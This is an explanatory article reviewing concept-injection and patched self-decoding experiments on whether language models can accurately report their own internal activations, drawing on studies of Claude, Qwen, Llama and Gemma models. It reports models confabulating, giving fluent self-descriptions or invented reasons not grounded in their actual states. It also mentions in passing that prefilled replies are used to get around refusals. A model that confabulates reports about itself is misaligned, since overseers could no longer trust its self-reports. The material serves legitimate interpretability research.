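# Noticing injected concepts and decoding patched activations: two tests of a language model's access to its own states

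## Two ways to ask a model about its own activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Since 2024, researchers have used two families of experiments to test whether a model can describe some of its activations, and each asks the model a very different question. In concept injection, they add a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations during a conversation and ask the model whether it detects anything. In patched self-decoding, they copy an activation into a marked position in a separate prompt, which is worded so that the model will describe whatever is at that position.

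### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Google's Gemma3-27B, and each layer has two blocks. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a block reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back to the vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and an activation is the value of that total at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a prediction of the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

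The feed-forward block processes each position separately. The attention block moves information between positions by selecting the earlier ones that seem relevant and adding part of what their residual streams contain at that layer to the current position's stream. Because attention cannot use later positions, a token's activations stay the same as more text follows, and the model can compute them once and keep them.

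When a model processes a question about what it was just doing, its attention blocks can read the stored results of its earlier computation as well as the earlier words. Its self-report could therefore draw on its past internal states, but this doesn't show that it does. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, points out that a model asked about an earlier intention could also ignore the stored results and work out from the text alone what it would have said.

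### Why a conversation cannot settle it

The obvious test is to ask the model. Suppose a user types "What is on your mind?" and the model answers that it keeps coming back to bread. Something related to bread may have been active in the residual stream and shaped the answer. Or the answer may just have been a likely continuation, because the training text is full of people saying what is on their minds. Lindsey points out that a model can learn from such text how to act like an introspective agent, whether or not it is one. The transcript looks the same in both cases, and further questions only produce more text with the same ambiguity. A fluent report that the described state did not cause is usually called confabulation.

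Conversation alone gives a researcher no knowledge of a model's internal state apart from the model's own report, and no way to vary that state while keeping the prompt fixed. Intervening on the activations provides both. The researcher knows what was inserted, and if the answer changes when only the activation has changed, the activation helped produce the answer. However, this supports only a small part of what the model writes. If a model correctly identifies the inserted concept as bread and adds that the thought feels oddly insistent, the experiment supports the first claim but provides no evidence for the second.

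### Adding a vector and replacing one

Concept injection uses addition. The researcher picks a layer and a run of token positions, and at each of them

h becomes h + αv

where h is the activation already there, v is the concept vector and α is a number that sets the strength. Whatever the model had computed at that position stays in the sum.

Patching replaces an activation h with h*, which comes from somewhere else and is sometimes rescaled or otherwise transformed first. This erases the old content at that position but leaves the other positions unchanged, and the model continues computing from that layer upwards. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) stress in *Patchscopes* that once the activation is transferred, nothing more can leak in from the prompt it came from. Later layers can still add knowledge, so a good description does not prove that the activation held all of the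 information in it.

To get a vector for "bread", one of the 50 words in his main experiments, Lindsey asks the model "Tell me about bread." and records the activation on the last token before the reply. That activation also reflects things unrelated to bread, such as the fact that someone has made a request and an answer is due. So he repeats the request with 100 other words, including "desks", "gondolas" and "glaciers", and subtracts their average activation. The remainder only roughly represents what distinguishes bread from the other words, since the vector may also carry meanings for the model besides the intended one.

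Papers differ in how they build the concept vector and how they set its strength. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) takes the activation on the noun itself and, for most models, rescales the difference to length one. Lindsey tries α at 1, 2, 4 and 8, while *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) sets the length of the added vector to a chosen multiple of the average length of the model's activations. Comparing strengths across papers can therefore mislead, because a strength of 4 doesn't mean the same thing in each.

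### Bread as an injected thought

In Lindsey's main experiment, the model first reads a short explanation. The writer introduces himself as an interpretability researcher with access to the model's network, who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into its mind. He says he will do so on half the trials and that the other half will be controls. He then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection of the bread vector starts at the blank line just before the words "Trial 1" and continues through the rest of the question and every token of the reply, so the model processes the explanation with its activations unaltered.

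To succeed, the model must say that it detects something and then identify it as bread or something closely related. A reply fails if it is garbled or if it says "bread" before reporting an injected thought. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies.

The researcher tells the model in the prompt that "nothing is there" is the right answer half the time. The researcher also runs trials without injecting a vector, and the false positive rate is the share of these in which the model claims to detect something. Without that rate, a "yes" is not evidence of detection, because a model that always said yes would be correct on every trial with an injection.

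*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which moves the experiment to models with public weights, scores the two halves of the answer separately. Detection means reporting that an injection occurred, and identification means naming the concept. Identification is the less surprising of the two, because adding a bread direction late in the network pushes the model towards the word "bread" whether or not anything in it has registered an intrusion. But nothing about bread favours "yes" over "no". To get from a bread-like activation to "yes", the model has to compute something further, such as whether the activation fits the rest of the context. (A vector might of course just make the model more agreeable, and researchers have to check for that.)

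In a variant from the same paper, the experimenters begin the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", and the model only has to supply the noun. This measures how well the model can name the concept when it doesn't decide whether to report one, and it also prevents the model from answering "nothing".

The standard prompt includes an explanation of what injections are and how often to expect them. A correct "yes" answers a direct question, so it doesn't show that the model would notice an injection without being asked. Claims of spontaneous noticing need an experiment with a different prompt.

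### Bread as the meaning of a blank token

The same vector can also be inserted in place of a word in a prompt. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) use the prompt 'What is the meaning of "TOKEN"?' and supply the start of the reply, which repeats the phrase and stops where the definition should begin. Before the first layer, they replace the vector for the placeholder TOKEN with the one under study, usually rescaled, and let the model finish the sentence. They build their vectors by Lindsey's recipe, for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, so the procedure applies to the bread vector without changes.

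This prompt reads like a vocabulary question and doesn't mention a researcher, an injection or the model's internals. The model succeeds if it completes the sentence with a recognisable description of bread, and it doesn't have to say that it detected anything.

The prompt also leaves no room for the model to answer that nothing is there. The reply opens as if the token has a meaning, so the model would tend to define even a meaningless vector. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) ran a very similar prompt on directions extracted from a model's activations by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to break activations into simpler parts. The model gave contradictory meanings when the inserted vector was too weak, and generic ones, something like a word or phrase that refers to something specific, when it was too strong. Someone who didn't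 already know the right answer would not recognize any of these outputs as a failure.

The blank token does not dependably yield "bread". When Pepper and colleagues inserted vectors at one fixed scale into a model with no training for the task, its descriptions led them to the right topic in 0.04% of cases. They think the central weakness of the untrained method is that the model gives confident, fluent descriptions with no basis in the vector.

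Most patching experiments insert a whole activation from an ordinary text, without subtracting an average, into a receiving prompt that researchers call the inspection prompt. Its wording varies. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest "Tell me facts about X", with the activation in place of X. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions (Syria is a country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio an American actor) and ends with a placeholder for the model to describe. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) puts five copies of the activation where a user's message would be and begins the reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". All of these prompts presuppose that there is something to describe.

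A false positive rate has no direct counterpart in this set-up, because the model has no way to decline. Chen and colleagues offer a partial substitute, a relevancy score for each token of the description. The score is the token's probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it, given the same prompt and preceding words. Their example is the output "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have contained only the mountain, and the model may have added the tourism because sentences about Everest often continue that way. Low scores on the later words would suggest this. A high score doesn't show that a word is accurate, since a word can depend on the activation and still describe it wrongly.

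The two methods also insert the vector at different depths. Lindsey's injections work best about two thirds of the way through the network, where the vector is added to results the model has already computed. The dictionary-style method inserts it at or near the bottom, so almost every layer processes it, much as it would an unfamiliar word in the input.

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

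An activation can influence what a model writes without the model reporting on that activation. Lindsey therefore uses "introspective awareness" only for descriptions of an internal state that meet four criteria.

The first requirement is accuracy, which means that the description must be true. A model fails this requirement by claiming to know a fact it doesn't know. The second is grounding, which means that the description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The statement "I am a transformer-based language model" is true, but it isn't grounded if the model produces it only because it was trained to.

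The third criterion, internality, requires that the internal state's influence on the model's report not run through the model's own output. Suppose an injection makes a model talk about bread, and after several sentences the model concludes that it must be preoccupied with bread. That report fails the criterion, because anyone reading the transcript could have concluded the same.

The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation. The model must internally represent that it is in the state, not just be in it, and must do so before or while it gives the report. For example, a model asked what it is thinking about may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and the injected vector then makes the next word "bread". The sentence is accurate and grounded, and it does not rely on earlier output. But the model may not have registered that it was thinking about bread before it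 produced the word.

Lindsey designed the injection experiment to meet these criteria. The added vector tests grounding, and the rule that detection must come before the concept word protects internality. He acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. The yes-or-no question helps because "bread" doesn't answer it, so the model needs some step beyond having the concept of bread active. It is unclear how sophisticated that step must be. A fairly crude detector of activations that don't suit their context might be enough to produce the "yes", and it is debatable whether its signal would count as a representation of the model's own state.

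Lindsey writes that patched self-decoding does use a model's access to its internal states, but that it "tricks" the model into analysing them without awareness of doing so. This counts heavily against the method under his definition of introspection. It may hardly matter to someone who mainly wants to know what an activation contains, provided the description is accurate and grounded. Some others define introspection by privileged access, meaning that the model has an advantage over an outside observer in describing its own states.

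## Claude models asked to report injected thoughts

Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected concept and named it correctly on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. On 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey published these results in October 2025, when Opus 4.1 was Anthropic's newest large model. In most of his other experiments, he tries to find out why the model sometimes detects injected concepts while reliably avoiding false alarms.

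He tested nine released Claude models, from the Claude 3 family to Opus 4.1. He also tested some of their base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no training as an assistant, and "helpful-only" variants, which start from the same base models but were trained to avoid refusing requests.

### Choosing concepts and grading replies

Lindsey made his first vectors from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In one case, he subtracted the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt written in capital letters, then injected the difference. Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern and connected it with loudness or shouting. Lindsey calls such examples cherry-picked because he chose the prompts and injection strengths, though he did not select among the replies.

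For the measurements, he used the recipe based on "Tell me about bread." with 50 randomly selected words. Most name things (dust, trumpets, dirigibles, milk), and a few are abstract (secrecy, peace). He injected each vector at the same layer it came from. A poor result at a layer can therefore mean that the layer represents the concept badly or that later layers cannot use the injected vector. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and sampled replies of up to 100 tokens.

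A reply passed only if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before correctly naming it. "Yes, I detect a [word]" failed because it could describe a physical object. A reply that denied having thoughts counted as incoherent, so a model trained to deny any inner life would score low regardless of what its network could detect.

The instructions are less strict about the order. They allow the model to report the thought "prior to, or along with" the word, and one acceptable answer they list is "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept. That answer is very close to "I am thinking about love", Lindsey's example of a report that requires no earlier recognition. Any successes of that form are weaker evidence than replies that open with "Yes, I detect an injected thought".

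Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, contrasts the experiment with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which the company injected a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge into a model. The model talked about the bridge constantly and seemed to notice its obsession only after doing so many times.

### One trial in five

The 20% figure represents about ten of 50 trials and comes from the best layer and strength in a large sweep. Selecting the best result afterwards tends to overstate the success rate, but the effect is probably small here, since strengths 2 and 4 did about equally well and a separate run with a modified prompt gave 18%. Lucky guessing is also unlikely to explain the result, because the model has to name the concept without a list to choose from.

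The successful replies vary in confidence. Given the vector for "constellations", Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper. Given the one for "secrecy", it suggested that the thought was about concealment or privacy, but said it might only be reacting to the nature of the task. Many replies also describe the thought as artificial or as standing out from the flow of the conversation, though the prompt may have suggested such descriptions.

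Lindsey built 50 further vectors for each of five categories of concept. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", but it also had some success with famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs.

Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and the other released models did worse. Among the others, success did not closely follow general capability. Anthropic thinks introspective abilities will likely grow as models become more capable, but the evidence here for such a trend comes largely from two closely related models. Lindsey notes that the models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of any difference in their performance.

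Post-training had a large effect. Some of the helpful-only models often claimed to detect thoughts on trials without an injection. On these trials, the helpful-only version of Opus 4 named "apple" and "elephant" most often. But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 were right on injection trials significantly more often than they raised false alarms. Some older released models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and Lindsey suggests that their ordinary training hides an ability that still shows in the helpful-only versions.

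The base models had fairly high false positive rates, and none achieved a net score above zero. The net score is the rate of correctly named injections minus the rate of false positives. A model gets credit on an injection trial only if it names the right concept, but any claim of detection on a control trial counts against it. Suppose a base model said "yes" on 60% of injection trials and 40% of control trials, but named the concept on only 10% of injection trials. Its net score would be −30 percentage points, even though its "yes" carried some information about whether a concept had been injected. So the result shows that base models can't do the whole task, but they may still be weakly sensitive to injections.

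### Other reasons for a "yes"

A concept vector might make a model more agreeable, or less sure of itself, and either effect could turn a "no" into a "yes". To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". Ten were factual, such as "Do most spiders have six legs?", and ten were about the model, such as "Do you get tired?" The injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often. At high strengths its replies became incoherent, neither yes nor no, but not at strength 2, which he used for the main result.

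This rules out a push towards "yes" strong enough to change the answer to any question. The test could miss a weaker push, because he counted answers, and a model's "no" may be harder to change on a question about spiders than on one about its own unusual situation. Researchers working with open models have measured the push directly, by comparing the scores the network gives to "yes" and "no" before it chooses a word. *Introspection or entropy?* found that injection raised the score for "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole increase in its small models to a general shift of this kind. These results don't necessarily apply to Opus 4.1, but they make the twenty questions less reassuring as a safeguard than they first appear.

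Another possibility is that the vector only makes the model more likely to talk about bread. The model might then plan its answer around that word and say "Yes, I detect an injected thought" because this is the easiest way to bring it up, without having detected the injection. Lindsey changed the last line of the prompt so that a model detecting nothing should "tell me about a concept of your choice", which let it answer "no" and talk about bread anyway. Opus 4.1 still reported an injected thought on 18% of 50 trials, and its replies looked much the same as before. This is one of the better controls in the study because it removes the advantage of saying "yes" and changes little else.

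Morris and Plunkett (2025) raise a more general objection in *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention can cause both an internal state and an accurate report of it without the state causing the report. Naming the injected concept is vulnerable to this problem, but detecting an injection is much less so, because a vector for "bread" does not favour the answer "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the argument that this makes detection the strongest existing test against bypassing.

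### Vectors that stand for nothing in particular

Lindsey found that random vectors had no effect until he made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the length he used for the main result. Even then, Opus 4.1 noticed an injection on only 9 of 100 trials, though that is clearly more than the 0 of 100 without an injection. The model seems to respond much more readily to some directions than to others, so the size of the disturbance can't fully explain why it notices injections.

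Lindsey also injected concept vectors with their sign reversed. A reversed bread vector has no obvious meaning, but at strength 4 the reversed vectors were about as effective as the originals. With both random and reversed vectors, the words the model claimed to notice, including "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", followed no pattern he could see. He suspects that the model made these words up, but says that the detection may still be genuine. If so, a model can detect that something is off without identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) investigates this possibility in open models with 821 concepts.

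### How the trials fail

Opus 4.1 failed on most injection trials. When it failed at low strengths, it usually denied noticing an injected thought, perhaps only because the vector was too weak to notice. But it missed some concepts at strengths at which it reported others, so weakness does not explain every miss.

Sometimes the model denies detecting an injected thought even though the vector has plainly affected its reply. With the "ocean" vector, the model once replied that it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey counts this as a failure but allows that some introspective process might be at work beneath an impulse to refuse.

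At high strengths, the injected concept takes over the model's response. Under the "dust" vector, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Under the "vegetables" vector, it stopped responding as an AI and said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Stronger injections often produced garbled text. Injections are therefore usable only within a fairly narrow range of strengths, which differs from concept to concept.

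When Lindsey injected vectors at later layers, the model sometimes recognized the injection only after it had used the injected word. In one reply, where the word was "amphitheaters", the model first denied having an injected thought and said that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters". It then stopped, said this was odd, and reported the word as an injection. The rule about order excludes such replies.

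### What the forewarning contributes

To test how much the explanation in the standard prompt matters, Lindsey left it out, asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", and injected vectors at the best layer with strength 2. Affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42%, out of 50 trials, but only two of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. With "amphitheaters", the model described architectural spaces layered within its processing, and with "memories", it said something was happening with memory.

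The injection changed the answers, but we can learn little from the change. Without an injection, the model already said "yes" a fifth of the time, compared with never under the standard prompt. The injection added only about eleven affirmative replies, and nearly all the affirmative replies had no recognisable connection to the injected word. The injection could have produced these by disrupting the model in a general way. Even this shorter prompt contains a leading question, so the model was not volunteering that something had been done to it in the two suggestive replies.

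Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the original prompt improves the model's ability to detect injections, and that the ability may exist to a lesser degree in other contexts. The explanation might help in at least two ways. It may cause the model to check its own earlier activations, which it otherwise wouldn't do. Or the model may detect an irregularity with or without the explanation, but the explanation gives it a way to classify the irregularity and a reason to mention it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

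*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar dependence with a different procedure. The experimenters removed the vector before asking their question, so it could affect the answer only through the stored results for earlier tokens. Without an explanatory document, the injection had a negligible effect. When given a document about how a model might access those stored results, the model identified injections in 39.9% of cases and raised a false alarm in 0.8%. When given a poetic document instead, the model's average probability of answering "yes" was 47% without an injection, and injecting a concept lowered it.

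Lindsey also asked the models "What are you thinking about right now?" and "What's going on in your mind right now?" Neither prompt mentions anything unusual. He injected the vector at every token position. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 described themselves as thinking about the injected concept much more often than the other models did.

This is a weaker test because the model can begin "I am thinking about" and the vector then only has to supply the noun, although it looks like the more natural experiment. Lindsey accepts that an impulse to talk about the concept could explain the successes, but he still finds the differences between models suggestive. Those differences could also reflect how willing each model is to talk about having a mind.

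### Telling a thought from a line of text

Lindsey's vectors come from activations on text, so an injection might make the model process the conversation as if the word "bread" had appeared in it, and the model might then report a misread word as a thought. To check this, he gave models a sentence unrelated to the injected concept, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected the concept vector only on that sentence's tokens. He asked the model which word it thought about when it read the line in one version of the prompt, and asked it to repeat the line in the other.

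The injection stops at the end of the sentence, so it does not act directly on the tokens of the reply. The model has to use its attention blocks to retrieve the concept from results stored at earlier positions. This experiment is therefore a cleaner test of access to past states than the main one, in which the vector keeps acting on every token the model produces.

For the first prompt, a grading model chose which of ten words, one of them the injected concept, was closest to the reply, so chance was 10%. For the second, the model being tested had to repeat the sentence exactly. Lindsey scored each model by the share of 50 sentence and concept pairs on which it got both prompts right. Every model he compared scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest. Opus 4.1 could name the concept and still copy the sentence when the concept was injected at intermediate strengths in a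 range of layers. Its best layer was again about two thirds of the way through the model.

This result makes the misreading explanation much less plausible, since the injected word did not displace the real ones. It is little evidence of noticing, because the model is simply giving a word in response to a prompt for one. Lindsey does not find the result very surprising, since researchers already knew that middle and late layers hold more abstract representations than the words themselves. He also reports informally that the Opus models did much worse when "Answer immediately" was removed from the prompt. He treats the experiment as proof that the ability exists but does not claim that it is general.

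### Disowning a word the model did not choose

Users of a language model's programming interface can often write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. People use prefilling to get around refusals, and Anthropic trains Claude models to resist it. Lindsey gave models a sentence about a crooked painting on a wall, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled a random word, "bread", as the reply. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically apologised and called it an accident.

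A model could reach that verdict from the text alone or by referring back to what it had computed before the reply. To test which it was, Lindsey kept the transcript the same but injected the bread vector on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word, and asked again. This time Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional and said it had been thinking of a short story in which the word came after a line about a crooked painting.

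He repeated this for 50 pairs of sentences and words and counted how often the model disowned the reply. Injecting the matching concept within a particular range of layers reduced the rate. He also injected a different, random concept to control for the disturbance itself. Injecting the matching vector after the prefilled word, on the tokens of the follow-up question, did not produce a similar reduction. The timing matters, as one would expect if the model were checking the word against something it had computed earlier. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other models showed a smaller one.

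The scoring slightly favours the effect. Lindsey sampled only 20 tokens of each reply, and he did not count a model as disowning the word if it claimed the word and then retreated from its own explanation. Neither choice explains why the matching concept works better than a random one.

Lindsey describes the model as consulting its earlier "intentions", and part of this is well supported. The injection is effective at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, and it leaves the activations in the layers below unchanged. The model must therefore be using something from the upper half of the network at those earlier positions, beyond a record of the words. It is less clear that this is an intention. The injected vector may lead the model to represent the crooked painting as somehow associated with bread, and so to treat "bread" as a reasonable thing to have said. Lindsey mentions a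 spectrum of representations between the raw text and a plan to say a word, and the experiment does not establish exactly where on that spectrum the representation used by the model lies.

This experiment is the closest the study comes to testing introspection in ordinary use, because no one told the model about injections. But the model does not detect the injection. It treats the planted vector as its own earlier thought and makes up a reason for it, whereas in the main experiment it succeeds by identifying such a vector as foreign. Lindsey infers that the two abilities involve separate mechanisms, because injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect on the apologies.

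*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a later prefill experiment in which the model is again warned in advance. The prompt tells Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there is a 50% probability that researchers wrote the beginning of its response, and asks it to analyze the reply before giving a verdict. It suggests looking for abrupt changes of style and for phrasing the model would not naturally choose. The model could reach a correct verdict just by reading the text in this way, so the case for introspection again depends on intervening on the activations.

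### Holding a word in mind on request

In a fourth experiment, Lindsey tested whether models could control their internal states, this time without injecting anything. He asked each model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured the cosine similarity between its activations on the sentence and the vector for that word. Cosine similarity is high when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. In all the models, the similarity was higher after "think about aquariums" than after "don't think about aquariums". In most, it stayed above the level for unrelated control words even when the model was told not to think about the word.

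Promising a reward or punishment for thinking about the word had nearly the same effect as the direct instructions. Sentences that mention the word in a positive or negative way, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none. In Opus 4.1 the alignment disappeared by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it persisted to the end, which is closer to an impulse to say the word. Lindsey cautions that this control may not require introspective awareness under his definition, because the model does not report anything and an instruction that mentions aquariums could make later attention blocks carry the concept forward without any monitoring.

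### The smallest mechanisms that would do

Lindsey's preferred explanation for these results is a set of narrow circuits, each serving one task and perhaps borrowed from another function. He reached it by imagining the simplest computations that could produce the results, and did not trace the ones the model actually used. He sees no evidence for a general system that tracks the model's thoughts and can answer arbitrary questions about them.

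To explain the main experiment, he proposes an anomaly detector. A single feed-forward block could detect departures from a fixed baseline, with one neuron for each direction it monitors. The real mechanism would have to be somewhat more complex, because what counts as normal depends on the prompt. It may also monitor only certain directions, which would fit the uneven success across concepts and the poor results with random vectors. Concept injection does not occur in training, so the detector must have developed for another purpose, possibly to catch inconsistencies in ordinary text. Anthropic compares this to feathers, which may have evolved for warmth before they were used for flight.

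If this account is correct, the standard prompt supplies much of the interpretation, because it describes the specific kind of irregularity the model is asked about. That would help explain why so little of the effect remained when Lindsey asked only whether anything was unusual.

Even simpler mechanisms could explain the results of the other experiments. To separate thoughts from text, a model could use one set of attention heads (the units within an attention block, each with its own way of selecting earlier positions) to copy words and another to retrieve more abstract content, with the instruction determining which set is active. To recognize prefilled words, some heads could compare the word that appeared with the model's stored prediction of what would come next. For control of internal states, an instruction to think about a word could mark it as worth attending to, just as an instruction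 to write about it would.

Anthropic researchers have since examined what a model draws on when it names an injected thought. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in an activation affects the final layer at the same position and later ones, and average over a thousand prompts:

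J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "lightning" makes the model more likely to output "lightning" now or later, on average across contexts.

The researchers used a variant of Lindsey's prompt and started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. With nothing injected, Sonnet 4.5 was most likely to name an elephant. The lens already showed "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the user's question, which suggested that the model takes its answer partly from activations stored there. When the researchers injected the "lightning" direction on the user's message alone, the model named lightning only at the appropriate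 place in its reply. Across concepts, it reported the injected one in most trials.

They then took concept vectors made by Lindsey's recipe and split each into a combination of up to 16 word directions and a remainder. The combination contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance at the median, but when they rescaled both parts to the same size, it produced correct reports nearly as often as the pure word directions did. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. Most of what Lindsey injects as "bread" therefore seems to contribute little to the model's ability to name it. The part that matters is closely tied to words the model is ready to say, which makes naming look less like inspecting the whole state. The reply in this experiment already claimed a detection, so the result applies to identifying the concept, and the initial "yes" could have a different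 source.

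## Detection and identification come apart in open-weight models

Claude Opus 4.1 passed Lindsey's main test about 20% of the time. Passing required it to both report an injection and name the concept, so that rate combines two abilities. Experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show that a model can have one ability without much of the other. These models often report an injection correctly but name the wrong concept. Researchers can also make the naming much more or less accurate while changing the detection rate far less.

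### Models that detect an injection and say "apple"

The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald ran a large version of Lindsey's experiment for *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They used Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama model. They added 771 common nouns to Lindsey's 50 words, for a total of 821 concepts. They injected each concept at 15 layers and five strengths in Qwen (61,575 trials) and at eight layers and four strengths in Llama (26,272 trials).

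Both models detected injections best at layer 30, where Qwen claimed detection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, averaged over injection strengths. They named the injected concept correctly much less often. Qwen's rate was at most 13.9% at any layer and Llama's at most 12.9%, even though the grading model accepted any answer with a related meaning, such as "weather" for "lightning".

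Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none, but Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 such trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama. Zero false positives in 30 trials is compatible with an underlying rate of nearly 10%, which is still far below 53.9%.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, the concept was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high in both models. No one has fully explained why "apple" is so common. It may be Qwen's default noun, since the model gives it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". But that probability drops to 2.4% for "Pick a random word", and it is almost zero at every layer for the injection prompt with nothing injected. Llama's wrong answers also favour "apple", even though its top answer to "Name a word" is "Cloud". Even when "apple" is excluded, both models' wrong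 answers tend to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts that Lederman and Mahowald injected.

They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model registers that something is unusual without registering what, and fills in a stock answer when prompted for the content. They compare this to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people make up the content of their reports after the fact.

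The paper argues in part that wrong guesses would resemble the injected concept if the model had some access to it. The grading weakens this argument because guesses that resembled the concept counted as correct, so "cold" for "snow" would never appear among the wrong guesses. The frequency of "apple" as a guess is better evidence against such access, since a model with partial access to "snow" would have little reason to say "apple" so often.

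### What to do with garbled answers

The studies differ in how they count the garbled replies that strong injections produce. Lederman and Mahowald exclude them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues (including Lindsey), counts them as failures to detect, and Lindsey's 20% is also a share of all trials. Suppose 100 injections produce 60 garbled replies, 16 claims of detection and 24 denials. The detection rate is 40% if the garbled replies are excluded and 16% if they count as failures.

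There are reasons both to exclude garbled replies from the detection rate and to include them. A garbled reply doesn't show whether the model noticed the injection. But a rate that excludes garbled replies covers only trials where the model stayed coherent, and the vector may have had a weaker effect in those. The choice matters most at high strengths and in late layers, where many replies become incoherent.

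For Llama, Lederman and Mahowald also kept only the strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at the best layer, which raises the average. Qwen's peak of 53.9% is uncertain too, because in a later comparison in the same paper its detection under the standard prompt is at most 36.6% between layers 20 and 80. The paper does not reconcile the two figures. These choices have less effect on the gap between the detection and naming rates, because both come from the same replies.

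### Changing one without the other

A low rate of correct names might only mean that naming is the harder part of a single task. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald tried to change the detection and identification rates separately.

In the standard conversation, the model says "Ok." after the explanation of the experiment. One variant of the experiment replaced "Ok." with the concept itself, so that the model appeared to have said, for example, "Bread." for no reason. Without an injection, the models still never claimed to detect one, so an odd word in the transcript was not enough to produce a "yes". With an injection, the word helped naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gain was 17.7 percentage points for naming (from 6.1% to 23.8%) and 11.4 points for detection (from 22.7% to 34.1%). The difference was small in Llama, where the largest gains were 9.3 and 7.8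 points. Seeing the answer naturally helps a model give it, but the hint would add little if the model had already identified the concept when it detected the injection.

In another experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the user's question, so no vector was acting on Qwen while it wrote its reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at layer 50 and above, the model mentioned the concept much less often. Much of the correct naming at those layers therefore seems to come from the vector pushing the reply towards the concept's word. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference to naming. This is a problem for the argument because these include the layers where Lederman and Mahowald are most confident, based on other controls, that the detection is real.

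Correct names also took longer to appear. Across injections at layers 20 to 35, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35. Qwen often gave its answer on detection with its first token, according to a grading model that processed the replies a word at a time. The prompt asks about detection first, so that order means little by itself. The delay between wrong and right names is more informative, because it suggests that the model outputs "apple" by default unless the continuing injection has had time to shift the reply towards the right word.

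Macar and colleagues separated detection from identification in a different way, using Gemma3-27B. They measured how often the model names the injected concept correctly when its reply already opens with a claim of detection, which they call forced identification. The model detects injections best in the middle layers, but forced identification improves as the injection moves towards the last layers. A vector injected late pushes the model almost directly towards saying the concept's word, but few layers remain in which the model could compute that the vector is out of place.

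They also tried a prompt that promised a reward for detecting an injection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives. So the models' "yes" answers are not only a way to bring up the concept.

### A general push towards "yes"

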